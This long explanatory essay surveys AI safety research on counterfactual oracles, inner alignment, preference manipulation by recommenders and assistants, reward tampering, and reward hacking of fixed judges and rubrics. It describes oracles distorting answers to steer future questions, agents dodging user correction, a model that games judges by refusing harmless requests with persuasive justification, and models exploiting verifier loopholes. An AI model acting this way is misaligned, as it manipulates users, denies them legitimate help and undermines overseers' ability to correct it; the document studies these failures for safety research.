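Armstrong and O'Rourke shut their oracle down before anyone reads its answer. Shutdown ends one run of the program but doesn't change the program's objective. If that objective includes scores from later runs, it can still depend on what readers do with today's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes how a counterfactual oracle with a good model of the real world could distort today's answer so that people later ask it questions it scores better on.

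Erasure gives almost no protection against this, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *q* be the probability of erasure. Suppose that a distorted answer loses *c* points if it goes to the scorer, and that if people read it, the oracle's score on each of *N* later questions improves by *g* points. The expected cost is *qc*. The expected gain is (1 − *q*) × *N* × *qg*, because people have to read the distorted answer and the later answers count only if they go unread. Both expressions contain *q*, which cancels, so distortion pays whenever

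(1 − q) × N × g > c

For example, if *c* is 1, *N* is 100 and *g* is 0.1, distortion pays until nine answers in ten go unread.

The scoring rule determines which questions the oracle would steer people towards. Under negative squared loss, every uncertain question lowers its expected total score, so it would gain from fewer and more predictable questions. Under 2*oF* − *o*², the best answer to a question with an expected figure of *m* earns *m*² on average, so it would gain from more questions, especially about large companies. A constant that stops an oracle from seeking readers has a similar side effect, because every additional question then raises the oracle's expected total score.

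Armstrong and O'Rourke insist on a one-episode aim for their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answers, but it has to choose them from a short list that its designers believe to be safe. If its aim extended over several questions, it could give a series of answers that were each harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, if designers are confident that all 32 possible 5-bit messages are safe, two such answers can still convey any of 1,024 10-bit messages that nobody has vetted.

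Limiting the aim to one episode may not be enough if the oracle reasons about systems like itself. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an oracle that weighs both what its choice causes and what it implies about the choices of similar systems. Such an oracle might accept a slightly worse score to help later versions, because earlier versions reasoning the same way would have bent their answers to help it. It might do this even though its objective is still only the current score. The authors hope that training will produce oracles that consider only what they cause, but a clever oracle of the other kind could behave identically on the training examples.

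Ofer, a commenter on Dai's post, suggested a stranger case in which the oracle might create many copies of itself that already have the right answer in memory, to make it likely that the current run is one of them. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared there, and Ofer agreed that the difficulty lay in what training produces.

### Whether training produces that aim

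Developers decide what training rewards, but they don't directly decide what the trained system aims at. Safety researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the two match. In the paper with the two-world diagram, Everitt and colleagues note that a system receives no reward once training ends, but they assume it acts as if it were still optimising the reward it was trained on.

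In the comments on Dai's post, Ofer, Dai, Christiano and another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, discussed which training methods produce systems that plan across episodes. Ofer began with a deliberately crude method that replaces all of a model's parameters at random after any episode in which it fails to achieve its goal, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. Each update depends only on the current episode, but if the process runs for long enough, it should produce a model that achieves its goal in every future episode, by whatever means.

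Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. If honest models succeed 90% of the time, they stay in place for an average of 10 episodes. Manipulative models that succeed 99.9% of the time by getting people to ask easy questions stay for an average of 1,000. Even if only one in a hundred randomly drawn models is manipulative, manipulative models will be in place about half the time.

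Dai answered that gradient descent shouldn't behave like this. It calculates each correction from a single episode, so it should move the parameters away from any setting that sacrifices the current score for later ones. Ofer accepted this, though he thought his argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms. In November 2019 he added that he no longer believed the argument applied to common practical methods.

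According to Hubinger, developers reward far-sightedness if they train a population of models and keep those that perform best across episodes. He also found it plausible that ordinary training would produce far-sighted systems without rewarding far-sightedness, because such systems might be simpler or easier for training to find.

Dai doubted this, arguing that a model probably has parameters that control how far ahead it plans and that gradient descent would keep turning them down. Hubinger replied that in current reinforcement learning, the discount that makes later rewards count for less applies only between steps within an episode, not between episodes. He added that a system acting in the real world, where one episode runs into the next, might naturally keep planning past the end of an episode. Dai explained that he had been thinking of an oracle trained on labelled examples, whose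 episodes need not have steps. But he conceded that inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should probably try to solve it in general.

Dai also asked how anyone could tell whether a training method respects episode boundaries, since Ofer's had seemed to respect them. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the method makes a policy more likely to emerge if it leads to high rewards in future episodes. Ofer's method clearly does, because only such policies survive. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge at least roughly on optimising the reward per episode. That describes what training selects for, and it doesn't rule out the far-sighted systems that Hubinger thought might appear even if training didn't reward them.

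Dai's argument about gradient descent is strong against an aim that makes scored answers worse, but it doesn't apply to an aim that never lowers the score during training. One reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* thought oracles would obviously be short-sighted by default. The reply on behalf of the post was that this was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes towards it and nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it. A predictable draw would be especially harmful here, because a far-sighted oracle could distort only the answers that people were going to read, without lowering its score.

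Simplicity might also favour safer systems. The same post argues that an oracle that reports its honest estimate is simpler than one that works out which report will maximise its score, because the second has to calculate the estimate too and then do more with it. This argument and Hubinger's both concern which programs training finds most easily, but they support opposite conclusions.

### Training that ignores consequences

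*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more recent approach, which is to build a predictor that has no goals for its answers to serve. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires a single system to have intelligence, goals, and ways of acting on the world. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to have intelligence but no goals and few ways of acting.

Bengio and colleagues develop the idea in what they call consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens when people use its predictions may influence which predictor the training selects. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy in use. They can record any effects of a prediction that they later observe as ordinary data for training a future system.

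A counterfactual oracle that keeps learning after release doesn't meet this standard. It never trains on a read episode, but people's reactions to its earlier answers shape the world in which its later answers are scored. This may not matter for a single oracle trained by gradient descent, for the reason Dai gave, but it would matter if developers ran several oracles in separate markets for a year and kept the one with the best unread scores. An oracle whose published forecasts had made its market easier to predict would have an advantage that erasure wouldn't remove.

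Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They count a predictor as dangerous if using it would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. In simplified notation, the bound is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

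How reassuring the bound is depends on *R* and *C*, and the theorem doesn't show that either is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones. They argue that *C* is modest because nothing in the training signal favours those errors. Hubinger's worry is a reason to doubt this second claim, since *C* would be large if training happened to find goal-directed systems easily.

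Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's weights could contain a hidden optimiser, but argue that it would have to either show up in the system's explanations of its answers or sustain a pattern of errors that training penalises. Their case is theoretical, and it concerns a predictor that, unlike today's chatbots, doesn't start from a pretrained language model. They suggest that experiments applying their method to a pretrained language model could provide evidence.

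### Accurate answers that do harm

An oracle with no motive to influence people still influences them, because they act on its honest forecasts. Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published, as in the newspaper's bank run. For these cases, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor supply only the probabilities and leave the choice between outcomes to a separate program with explicit criteria that people can audit.

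Predicting text creates a more serious problem, because an accurate prediction of a document contains whatever its author would write. Suppose someone asks an oracle to predict the most influential computer security paper of 2040, and a hostile AI system would write that paper. The paper might include code that gives the hostile system access to any computer that runs the code. The scorer would give the oracle full marks for reproducing the paper, even though the oracle had no hostile aim.

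Erasure creates one obstacle for such an author. The oracle predicts the paper as it would appear in a world where nobody read the prediction, so the author gains nothing in that world by addressing people who read the prediction in another. It would have to give up something in its own world to influence theirs.

Dai describes a related danger, that a hostile party could gain control of the oracle's training data or reward. For example, a company that controlled the profit database could enter inflated figures whenever an erasure occurred. The oracle would learn to forecast inflated profits, and the public would read those forecasts in later episodes. More speculatively, Dai suggests that the oracle might come to believe it is in a simulation whose operators will one day change its training signal, and answer accordingly.

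Dai asks whether an oracle that cannot predict human behaviour exactly might end up predicting something like a person with non-human values. The question also applies to Christiano's coin, where the system acts on its prediction of an overseer's verdict. If those predictions were right 99.9% of the time, a system making a million decisions a day would still make a thousand that the overseer would have rejected. Even if those were the most harmful decisions, they would barely lower the average score.

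Dai notes that none of these problems is unique to counterfactual oracles. But he still thinks it is wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs both safe and useful.

Limiting answers to a profit figure or a choice from 32 vetted options leaves a hostile author very little room to manipulate. Bengio and colleagues instead label most text in their training data as a claim by a particular source, so a user can ask how likely a claim is to be true rather than what someone would write. This keeps the hostile author's words out of the answer, but the author can still affect the data. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover deliberately corrupted data or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

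The random draw can ensure that the first of the five premises holds, if nobody exempts any answers from it. Hiding the answer ensures that the second premise holds as far as the answer's readers are concerned. Designers have to establish the rest by other means. This is far harder for a system that writes long documents and can predict how people will use them than for a network that memorised 26 profits.

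## Frozen and unexposed overseers

Most chatbot answers, unlike profit forecasts, can't be scored against a true figure, so somebody has to judge them. A frozen overseer would judge them by the user's standards at a reference date, and an unexposed overseer by the standards the user would have today without the system.

Carroll and colleagues define the frozen overseer and the unexposed overseer precisely enough to work out what a system would do to satisfy each. Their examples support part of the case for using these overseers, but in some of them the system does best by changing the real person, even though the overseer it is trying to satisfy never changes.

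### Scoring a person who changes

Researchers often model an AI system as taking a series of steps. At each step it observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, and it tries to make the total reward as large as possible. In the standard version, a Markov decision process, one fixed formula sets the rewards. Carroll and colleagues let the formula change with the person, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

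- *S* is the set of possible situations in the outside world.
- Θ (theta) is the set of possible states of the person. A state, θ, covers everything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T* gives the probability of each next situation and each next state of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
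- R_θ is the scoring formula of a person in state θ. There is one for every state.

Because *T* covers the person as well as the world, an action can change both.

The score that a person in state θ would give to step *t* is r(t, θ) = R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), where s_t is the situation, a_t is the action and s_{t+1} is the next situation. The person doesn't have to be in state θ when the step happens. For example, a sober person can rate a friend's decision to hand her the car keys while she was drunk.

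Three ways of adding up the scores correspond to three overseers:

Real-time reward = Σ_t r(t, θ_t)

Initial reward = Σ_t r(t, θ_0)

Natural-shifts reward = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × r(t, θ)

Σ_t means "add up over all the steps". In the real-time reward, θ_t is the person's state at step *t*, so the exposed overseer scores each step. In the initial reward, θ_0 is the person's state at the start, so the frozen overseer scores every step.

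The natural-shifts reward describes the unexposed overseer. It averages the scores from all the states the person might have reached without the system, weighting each score by the probability of that state. This probability, P(θ_t = θ | π_noop), is the probability that the person would be in state θ at step *t* if the system had always followed π_noop ("noop" is short for "no operation"), the policy, or rule for choosing actions, of doing nothing.

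Suppose a reader dislikes long articles and would give one a score of −10. Without the system, 40% of such readers would come to like long articles within a year and give one a score of 20. After a year, the frozen overseer still gives a long article −10, while the unexposed overseer gives it the average, 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2. Neither score depends on the real reader's opinion by then.

### Lock-in

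The example of Bob, who hates conspiracy theories until he sees one, shows how much the choice of judge matters. At each step, the system either shows him a conspiracy theory, which makes or keeps him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his original views.

| Bob's state | His score for doing nothing | His score for showing a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original views | 10 | −100 |
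| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, showing Bob a theory every time gives a real-time total of −100 + 9 × 100, or 800, while doing nothing gives 100. A judge frozen at Bob's original views reverses the ranking. Converting Bob no longer raises the score, so showing a theory every time totals −1,000, while doing nothing still totals 100.

If Bob is already a believer on the reference date, freezing has the opposite effect. The frozen believer scores ten theories at 1,000 in total and ten steps of inaction at −1,000. If Bob then returned by chance to his original views, the best-scoring response would be to show him another theory and convert him again, against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that updating the reference date may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for more theories whenever developers consult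 him.

A common way of training AI systems uses something like a frozen overseer. Developers collect people's judgements, train a model to predict them, and then train the system to score well according to that model. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences a user has at the outset. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them.

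Lock-in can also involve actively preventing a person's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot and a person earn 25 points for each finished dish. The person may also enjoy delivering onions or plates, and doing either task makes them enjoy it more. Someone who at first enjoys delivering only plates will enjoy both tasks equally after delivering one onion. A robot scored by the person's initial tastes gains when the person delivers plates, so it has a reason to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would help the team.

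### Changing the person to satisfy an old standard

A system with a frozen judge can still have a reason to change the real person, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. As a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score each further step −10. A judge frozen while Derek still has this ambition favours his writing poetry, so the system does best by making him a poet and keeping him one. After 50 steps as an unhappy poet, the real Derek's scores add up to −500, but the frozen judge still favours the plan.

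An unexposed overseer does no better. Without the assistant, Derek would never have tried living as a poet, so he would have stayed ambitious and kept approving of his ambition. Carroll and colleagues consider this result undesirable, though they acknowledge that such verdicts are judgement calls. Derek did, after all, want to be a poet at the cost of his happiness.

In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. By his original standard this scores 0, because he drinks the amount he originally wanted. The anxious Charlie scores it −5, because he now worries and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues find this outcome hard to assess, but a system with a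 frozen judge would choose it.

In both cases, the frozen judge wants the person to do something that the person will do only if changed. Derek doesn't write poems when he is contented, and Charlie doesn't drink two units of water when calm.

### The motive that freezing removes

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) identifies the motive that freezing does remove. It studies agents whose reward comes from a computer program that the agent could alter or a user could correct.

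In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly gives a point for each rock and takes one away for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the signs of the rewards. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive makes both signs positive and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

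Under current reward function optimisation, the agent evaluates every future it considers with the reward program in force now, so it gains nothing by making a later program more generous. The program is therefore frozen while the agent plans, but at the next step the agent uses whichever program is then in force.

Whether the agent also accepts correction depends on how it plans. If it foresees that a corrected program would make it collect diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because its present program counts diamonds as a loss. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with an agent that plans as if it would always follow its present program. This agent sees no advantage in avoiding the user, so it passes the user, receives the correction and then collects diamonds as the designers intended.

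Freezing the standard removes an agent's reason to make the standard easier to satisfy, but it can give the agent a reason to protect the standard from correction. The agent that ignores future changes to its program has neither reason if certain assumptions hold. The most important is that the reward program is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Freezing a judge blocks only the direct route, in which an output changes a standard and the changed standard gives a higher score. If the frozen judge cares about what people do, a system can still gain by changing what they want, because people's standards affect their actions. Charlie's target affects how much he drinks, and the cook's tastes affect which task they choose. A person's standards therefore don't come close to being private, though a program on a computer may.

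A system can also change people without gaining anything by it. Carroll and colleagues describe a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its reward doesn't depend on its users' views, but its random actions could still change them. Everitt and colleagues analyze only what an agent has a reason to do, and leave side effects to later work. Carroll and colleagues count side effects as influence too, by comparing how a person's standards develop under the best-scoring policy with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing.

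### Standards that would have developed anyway

The unexposed overseer addresses lock-in by letting the standard change for reasons other than the system's influence. If Bob started as a believer and the system did nothing, he would return to his original views after one step. The believer therefore scores only the first step, and the original Bob scores the other nine. The best plan is to show one last theory and then stop, which earns 100 + 9 × 10 = 190.

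This depends on when the do-nothing period begins. Suppose the system recalculates at every step what Bob would become if it did nothing from then on. The result for the present step is always Bob as he already is, so the system shows him a theory, which keeps him a believer, and the same thing happens at the next step. Carroll and colleagues find that a system planning this way never stops showing him theories. The reference point has to stay fixed at a time before the system had any influence.

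Everitt and colleagues describe a similar design for reward programs. The agent estimates what the program would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, then tries to score well under that estimate. In the world of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would then have corrected the program to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. If the safe policy had been to stand still, the user would never have corrected the program, and the agent would have collected rocks. The meaning of "unexposed" therefore depends on what the system is assumed to do in the imagined world.

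*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the approach beyond overseers. It treats some parts of the world, such as a user's preferences, as delicate, meaning that a system should not use them as a means to an end. The system compares actions using an altered model of the world, in which its actions have their usual effects on everything except the delicate parts.

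They illustrate this with a person blocking a short path to a goal. The agent can take a long path for a small reward, or push the person into the river and then take the short path. An agent that maximises ordinary reward pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing offers no advantage and it takes the long path. It still responds to where the person really is, so in a version of the experiment where agents sometimes act at random, an agent that has pushed the person in by accident goes on to take the short path.

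The same treatment of preferences would let a recommender system serve chess videos to someone who has taken up chess, without giving it a reason to get him interested in chess. The system could still change his interests by accident. According to Carroll and colleagues, the approach assumes that accidental changes are generally less harmful than changes a system has a reason to make. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. Many real settings don't appear to meet it, and neither does their own simulated recommender system.

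### When a standard counts as uninfluenceable

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general test for standards of this kind. The test applies to an agent that learns what it should aim for while acting on what it has learned so far. The learning process is riggable if the agent can steer it towards an aim that is easier to achieve. The robot that could decide who received a wristband illustrates the same idea.

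A riggable process can lead an agent to choose a plan that is worse by every standard it might learn. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person originally scores inaction 5 and influence 0. After being influenced, she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, but influence raises both scores by 20. Over three steps, influencing her twice and then stopping has a real-time total, in which each step is scored by her standards at the time, of 0 + 20 + 25, or 45, while inaction totals 15.

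Now hold her standard fixed and compare the same two plans:

| Standard applied to all three steps | Influence twice, then stop | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 15 |
| Influenced | 65 | 75 |

The plan with the higher real-time total scores 10 points lower whichever standard applies. A frozen overseer would reject it, and so would an unexposed one, because the person stays in her original state without the system.

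Preventing an agent from steering in a preferred direction isn't quite enough. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* uses a child asking their parents for career advice as its running example. Suppose the parents are equally likely to say law or medicine, but getting an answer takes a year. The child could toss a coin and treat the result as the parents' advice. The odds are still 50–50, so the child hasn't favoured either career, but the choice no longer depends on what the parents think. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes this problem, in which an agent randomises its own preferences when real learning is slow or incomplete.

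An uninfluenceable process rules this out, because what the agent learns depends only on facts outside its control. In the example, those facts would be the parents' actual opinions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

A verdict recorded in January passes this test, because nothing the system does in June can alter it. The verdict a person would have reached without the system also passes, since it doesn't depend on what the system actually did. But developers can only estimate this unexposed verdict, and the system may be able to influence the data they use. For example, if they consult people who have never used a chatbot, those people may have been influenced by friends who use one every day.

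An agent that cannot influence the standard at all still has a reason to find out what the standard is. That is usually desirable, because an agent that is unsure what its user wants should ask. But Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent could also seek this information in bad ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

### Estimating preferences that nobody has

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to estimate an unexposed person's preferences from behaviour. They used simulated users, whose true preferences the experimenters knew but the model did not.

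Their model learns from users' histories how preferences change under different recommendations. It can then predict, before anyone deploys a new recommender, how that recommender would change its users. To decide which changes are safe, the researchers compare a recommender's choices with the preferences users had at the start and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The first set corresponds to a frozen overseer and the second to an unexposed one, except that the second assumes random recommendations instead of no recommender.

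They then trained recommenders with a penalty for departing from these safe changes, and these recommenders stayed significantly closer to the changes than those trained without it. The model's estimates also correlated strongly with evaluations based on the simulated users' true preferences, and usually ranked the recommenders in the same order.

The result shows that the method can work when real preferences follow the kind of rules the model assumes. The researchers had to specify how preferences lead to choices, and with real users they could only check whether the model predicted behaviour. A model might predict every click correctly and still be wrong about why people clicked. Someone who opens an alarming headline may like alarming news or may just be worried.

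### No credit for improvement

The unexposed overseer, however, can improve only as much as the person would have anyway, so a system gets no credit for helping someone judge better.

Suppose a student who prefers ornate essays learns, over a year with a tutor, to value evidence and clear argument. Without the tutor, she would still prefer ornament. If that untutored student scored the lessons, the tutor would do best by teaching her to write ever more ornately. A frozen overseer, in this case the student as she was before the lessons, would reward the same teaching.

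Carroll and colleagues give a harder case, in which an AI personal trainer can either nudge Diana to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, as she is now, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired and would object.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, so a frozen or unexposed overseer that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also leaves Diana inactive. Many people would approve of the first result and have doubts about the second, but no formula that uses only the scores and the possible changes can treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves out whatever makes exercise different from conspiracy theories, but they doubt that developers could include every relevant difference in practice.

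Developers could choose the better standard themselves and score the tutor by the judgement of a well-educated student, which Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward. Somebody then has to decide which state of the person to privilege, and Derek's case shows that optimising for one state can still push the real person into another.

Their own proposal avoids that choice. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among such policies, they look for one where no alternative would be rated higher in one state without being rated lower in another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. A tutor could pass the same test if the untutored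 student would also prefer the outcome of the lessons to having no tutor.

The rule is of little use when a person's possible selves disagree. Bob's original self rejects every conspiracy theory and Diana's tired self rejects every nudge, so in both cases the rule permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring by the person's actual views while forbidding any departure from how those views would have developed without the system. In most of their examples, this also permits only inaction.

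Experience with the system can also give people a legitimate reason to change their verdict. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, frozen and unexposed readers have never been disappointed by clickbait, so a system optimized to satisfy them serves it at every step. A far-sighted system scored by real readers, who learn to distrust clickbait, usually serves proper news. The exposed readers are better judges in this case because they have learned something true about the system.

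### Choosing between the two

The frozen and unexposed overseers treat the system's own influence alike. They differ over everything else that might change a person's mind.

| What changes the real person's standards | Frozen overseer | Unexposed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation by the system | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Honest persuasion by the system | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A change of mind for other reasons | Unaffected | Changes in the same way, for better or worse |
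| New facts from elsewhere | Unaffected, unless developers update the judge's beliefs | Takes them into account |
| New facts found by the system | Unaffected, unless someone presents them to the judge | Unaffected, unless someone presents them to the judge |

Both judges resist manipulation without anyone having to define it. This is a considerable advantage because people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. But both judges ignore sound arguments as well as dishonest ones. If a financial adviser shows a client that his savings plan will leave him poor at 70, the client may sincerely want a different plan. A judge who hasn't heard the argument will keep scoring the adviser by the old plan.

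When people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the system, the change can favour either the frozen or the unexposed judge. Chatbot Arena's voters have grown stricter, which favours the unexposed judge. But suppose that Bob's brother would have led him to believe conspiracy theories by the summer, whatever the system did. From then on, a system scored by the unexposed Bob would do best by showing conspiracy theories, while a judge frozen in the spring would still object to them.

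Because θ includes beliefs as well as preferences, a frozen judge does not account for new facts. For example, a user asks in January for daily reminders to take a dietary supplement, and in March regulators announce that it is contaminated. A judge frozen in January still rewards the reminders. The unexposed user would have heard the announcement and would want the reminders to stop.

If the system itself had discovered the contamination by comparing laboratory reports, neither judge would know about it. Everitt and colleagues note a corresponding weakness in their own design, which may ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. The better a system is at finding things out, the more often this will happen.

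Developers could freeze only the person's values and keep the beliefs up to date. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, which would also stop a system from gaining by deceiving the person. Developers would then have to decide which beliefs are correct. They would also have to separate beliefs from preferences, which current methods of learning from human judgements don't do. Someone who rejects a vaccine may fear a side effect that doesn't exist or object to vaccination on principle, and the rejection looks the same either way.

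Another option is to show the judge the system's evidence before asking for a verdict. The January user would then learn about the contamination and want the reminders to stop. But the system selects and presents the evidence, so it can influence the judge again.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a combined design in which the agent estimates what the user would have wanted, but plans as if the estimation method will never change. The agent therefore has no reason to stop anyone from changing the method. If the estimates start to cause problems, the user can replace them with the instructions currently in force. This gives the real user the final say, even if the system has already influenced that user.

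## What happens when models are trained against a fixed judge

If a model in training happens to produce an answer that a fixed judge wrongly accepts, training will make such answers more common, and the judge will keep accepting them because it is never updated.

Developers use three kinds of fixed standard when they train language models. The first is a reward model, a network that learned from people's comparisons to score answers and whose weights stay fixed while the language model trains. The second is a language model judge, a general-purpose model with fixed weights that grades answers according to written instructions. The third is a reference answer or a rubric, written before the model answers. A rubric lists criteria, such as "mentions the risk of dehydration", and assigns points to each.

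Reward models and language model judges have to read the output they score, so only the written text is independent of it. But something still has to compare the text with the output. A simple program can do this for numbers, but for most other answers developers use a language model, which also has to read the output.

### Judges that know the right answer

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges that were given a reference answer. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with the judge's verdict as its only reward. Earlier work had found that such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content.

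The model rarely gave such answers unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 sample answers belonged to the 14 worthless kinds the researchers were studying, and the model did not exploit the judge in control runs. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted examples in the model's earlier training data. In 12 of the 33 runs that followed, the model learned to give worthless answers that the judge accepted.

They could predict which of the judge's mistakes the model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model gave each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted that kind. Suppose the model gives 256 answers at each training step. If 2% are of one worthless kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, about three earn a reward. If 0.5% are of another worthless kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, about one does. The model will exploit the first kind sooner, although the second fools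 the judge more reliably. Using this product, they correctly predicted the first exploited mistake in all 12 runs, compared with six using the judge's error rate alone.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training method samples eight answers to a problem and reinforces each one by the amount its score exceeds the group's average, divided by the spread of scores. A worthless answer that the judge accepts gets a boost of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but only 0.5 if it is one of six. A judge's mistakes therefore do the most damage on problems the model can't yet solve, where few other answers are accepted.

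The researchers planted the bad answers, so their results don't show how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training. They do show that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of whether models will learn to exploit it. Of two related judges, models exploited the more accurate one in all three of its runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one. Another judge accepted almost none of the worthless answers, and no model learned to exploit it.

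### Errors in applying a rubric and gaps in the rubric

A rubric sets the criteria in advance, but a verifier still has to decide whether an answer meets them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the verifier's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B).

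Three leading models not used in the training then checked the verifier's verdicts. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the point-weighted share of criteria newly credited by the verifier that all three models rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

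By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. Often a criterion required two things and the verifier gave credit when the answer met only one. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by doctors, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger verifier, the score was still rising when training ended.

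A better verifier can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. The three checkers compared the strong-verifier medical model with the same model before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

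Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because of how the rubrics were structured. About 90% of the points were for including something, since it is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once.

### When the better judge is fooled too

Mahmoud and colleagues used stronger models to reveal a weaker model's mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where that check fails. They treated the verdicts of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct, trained smaller judges to imitate them, and then trained other models against the smaller judges.

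Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and most models trained against these eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the large model's scores for their answers fell. Training against a bigger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the large model also gave high scores to the models trained against them, but one high-scoring model had stopped doing its task. The researchers read its answers and found that it refused harmless requests and surrounded each refusal with text designed to convince a judge that refusing was right. Rewriting the large model's instructions to target this trick didn't help.

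The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged creative writing on a public benchmark, this model, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons.

Adding a second judge protects less than it seems to if both judges make the same mistakes. *CARE* (2026) similarly says that reward models trained on the same data share errors on unfamiliar answers, and that combining their scores doesn't remove these errors.

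Testing the judges beforehand would not have shown which would hold up better under training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the large model, the biggest immediate judge scored 87.8 and the smaller of the two reasoning judges scored 85.9.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured the basic pattern several years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of people. They had the gold model label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a fixed proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its outputs.

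They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation and fitted a curve to each method:

Best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)

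Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here *R* is the gold score, which starts at 0, and *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from the original ones. *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that gain.

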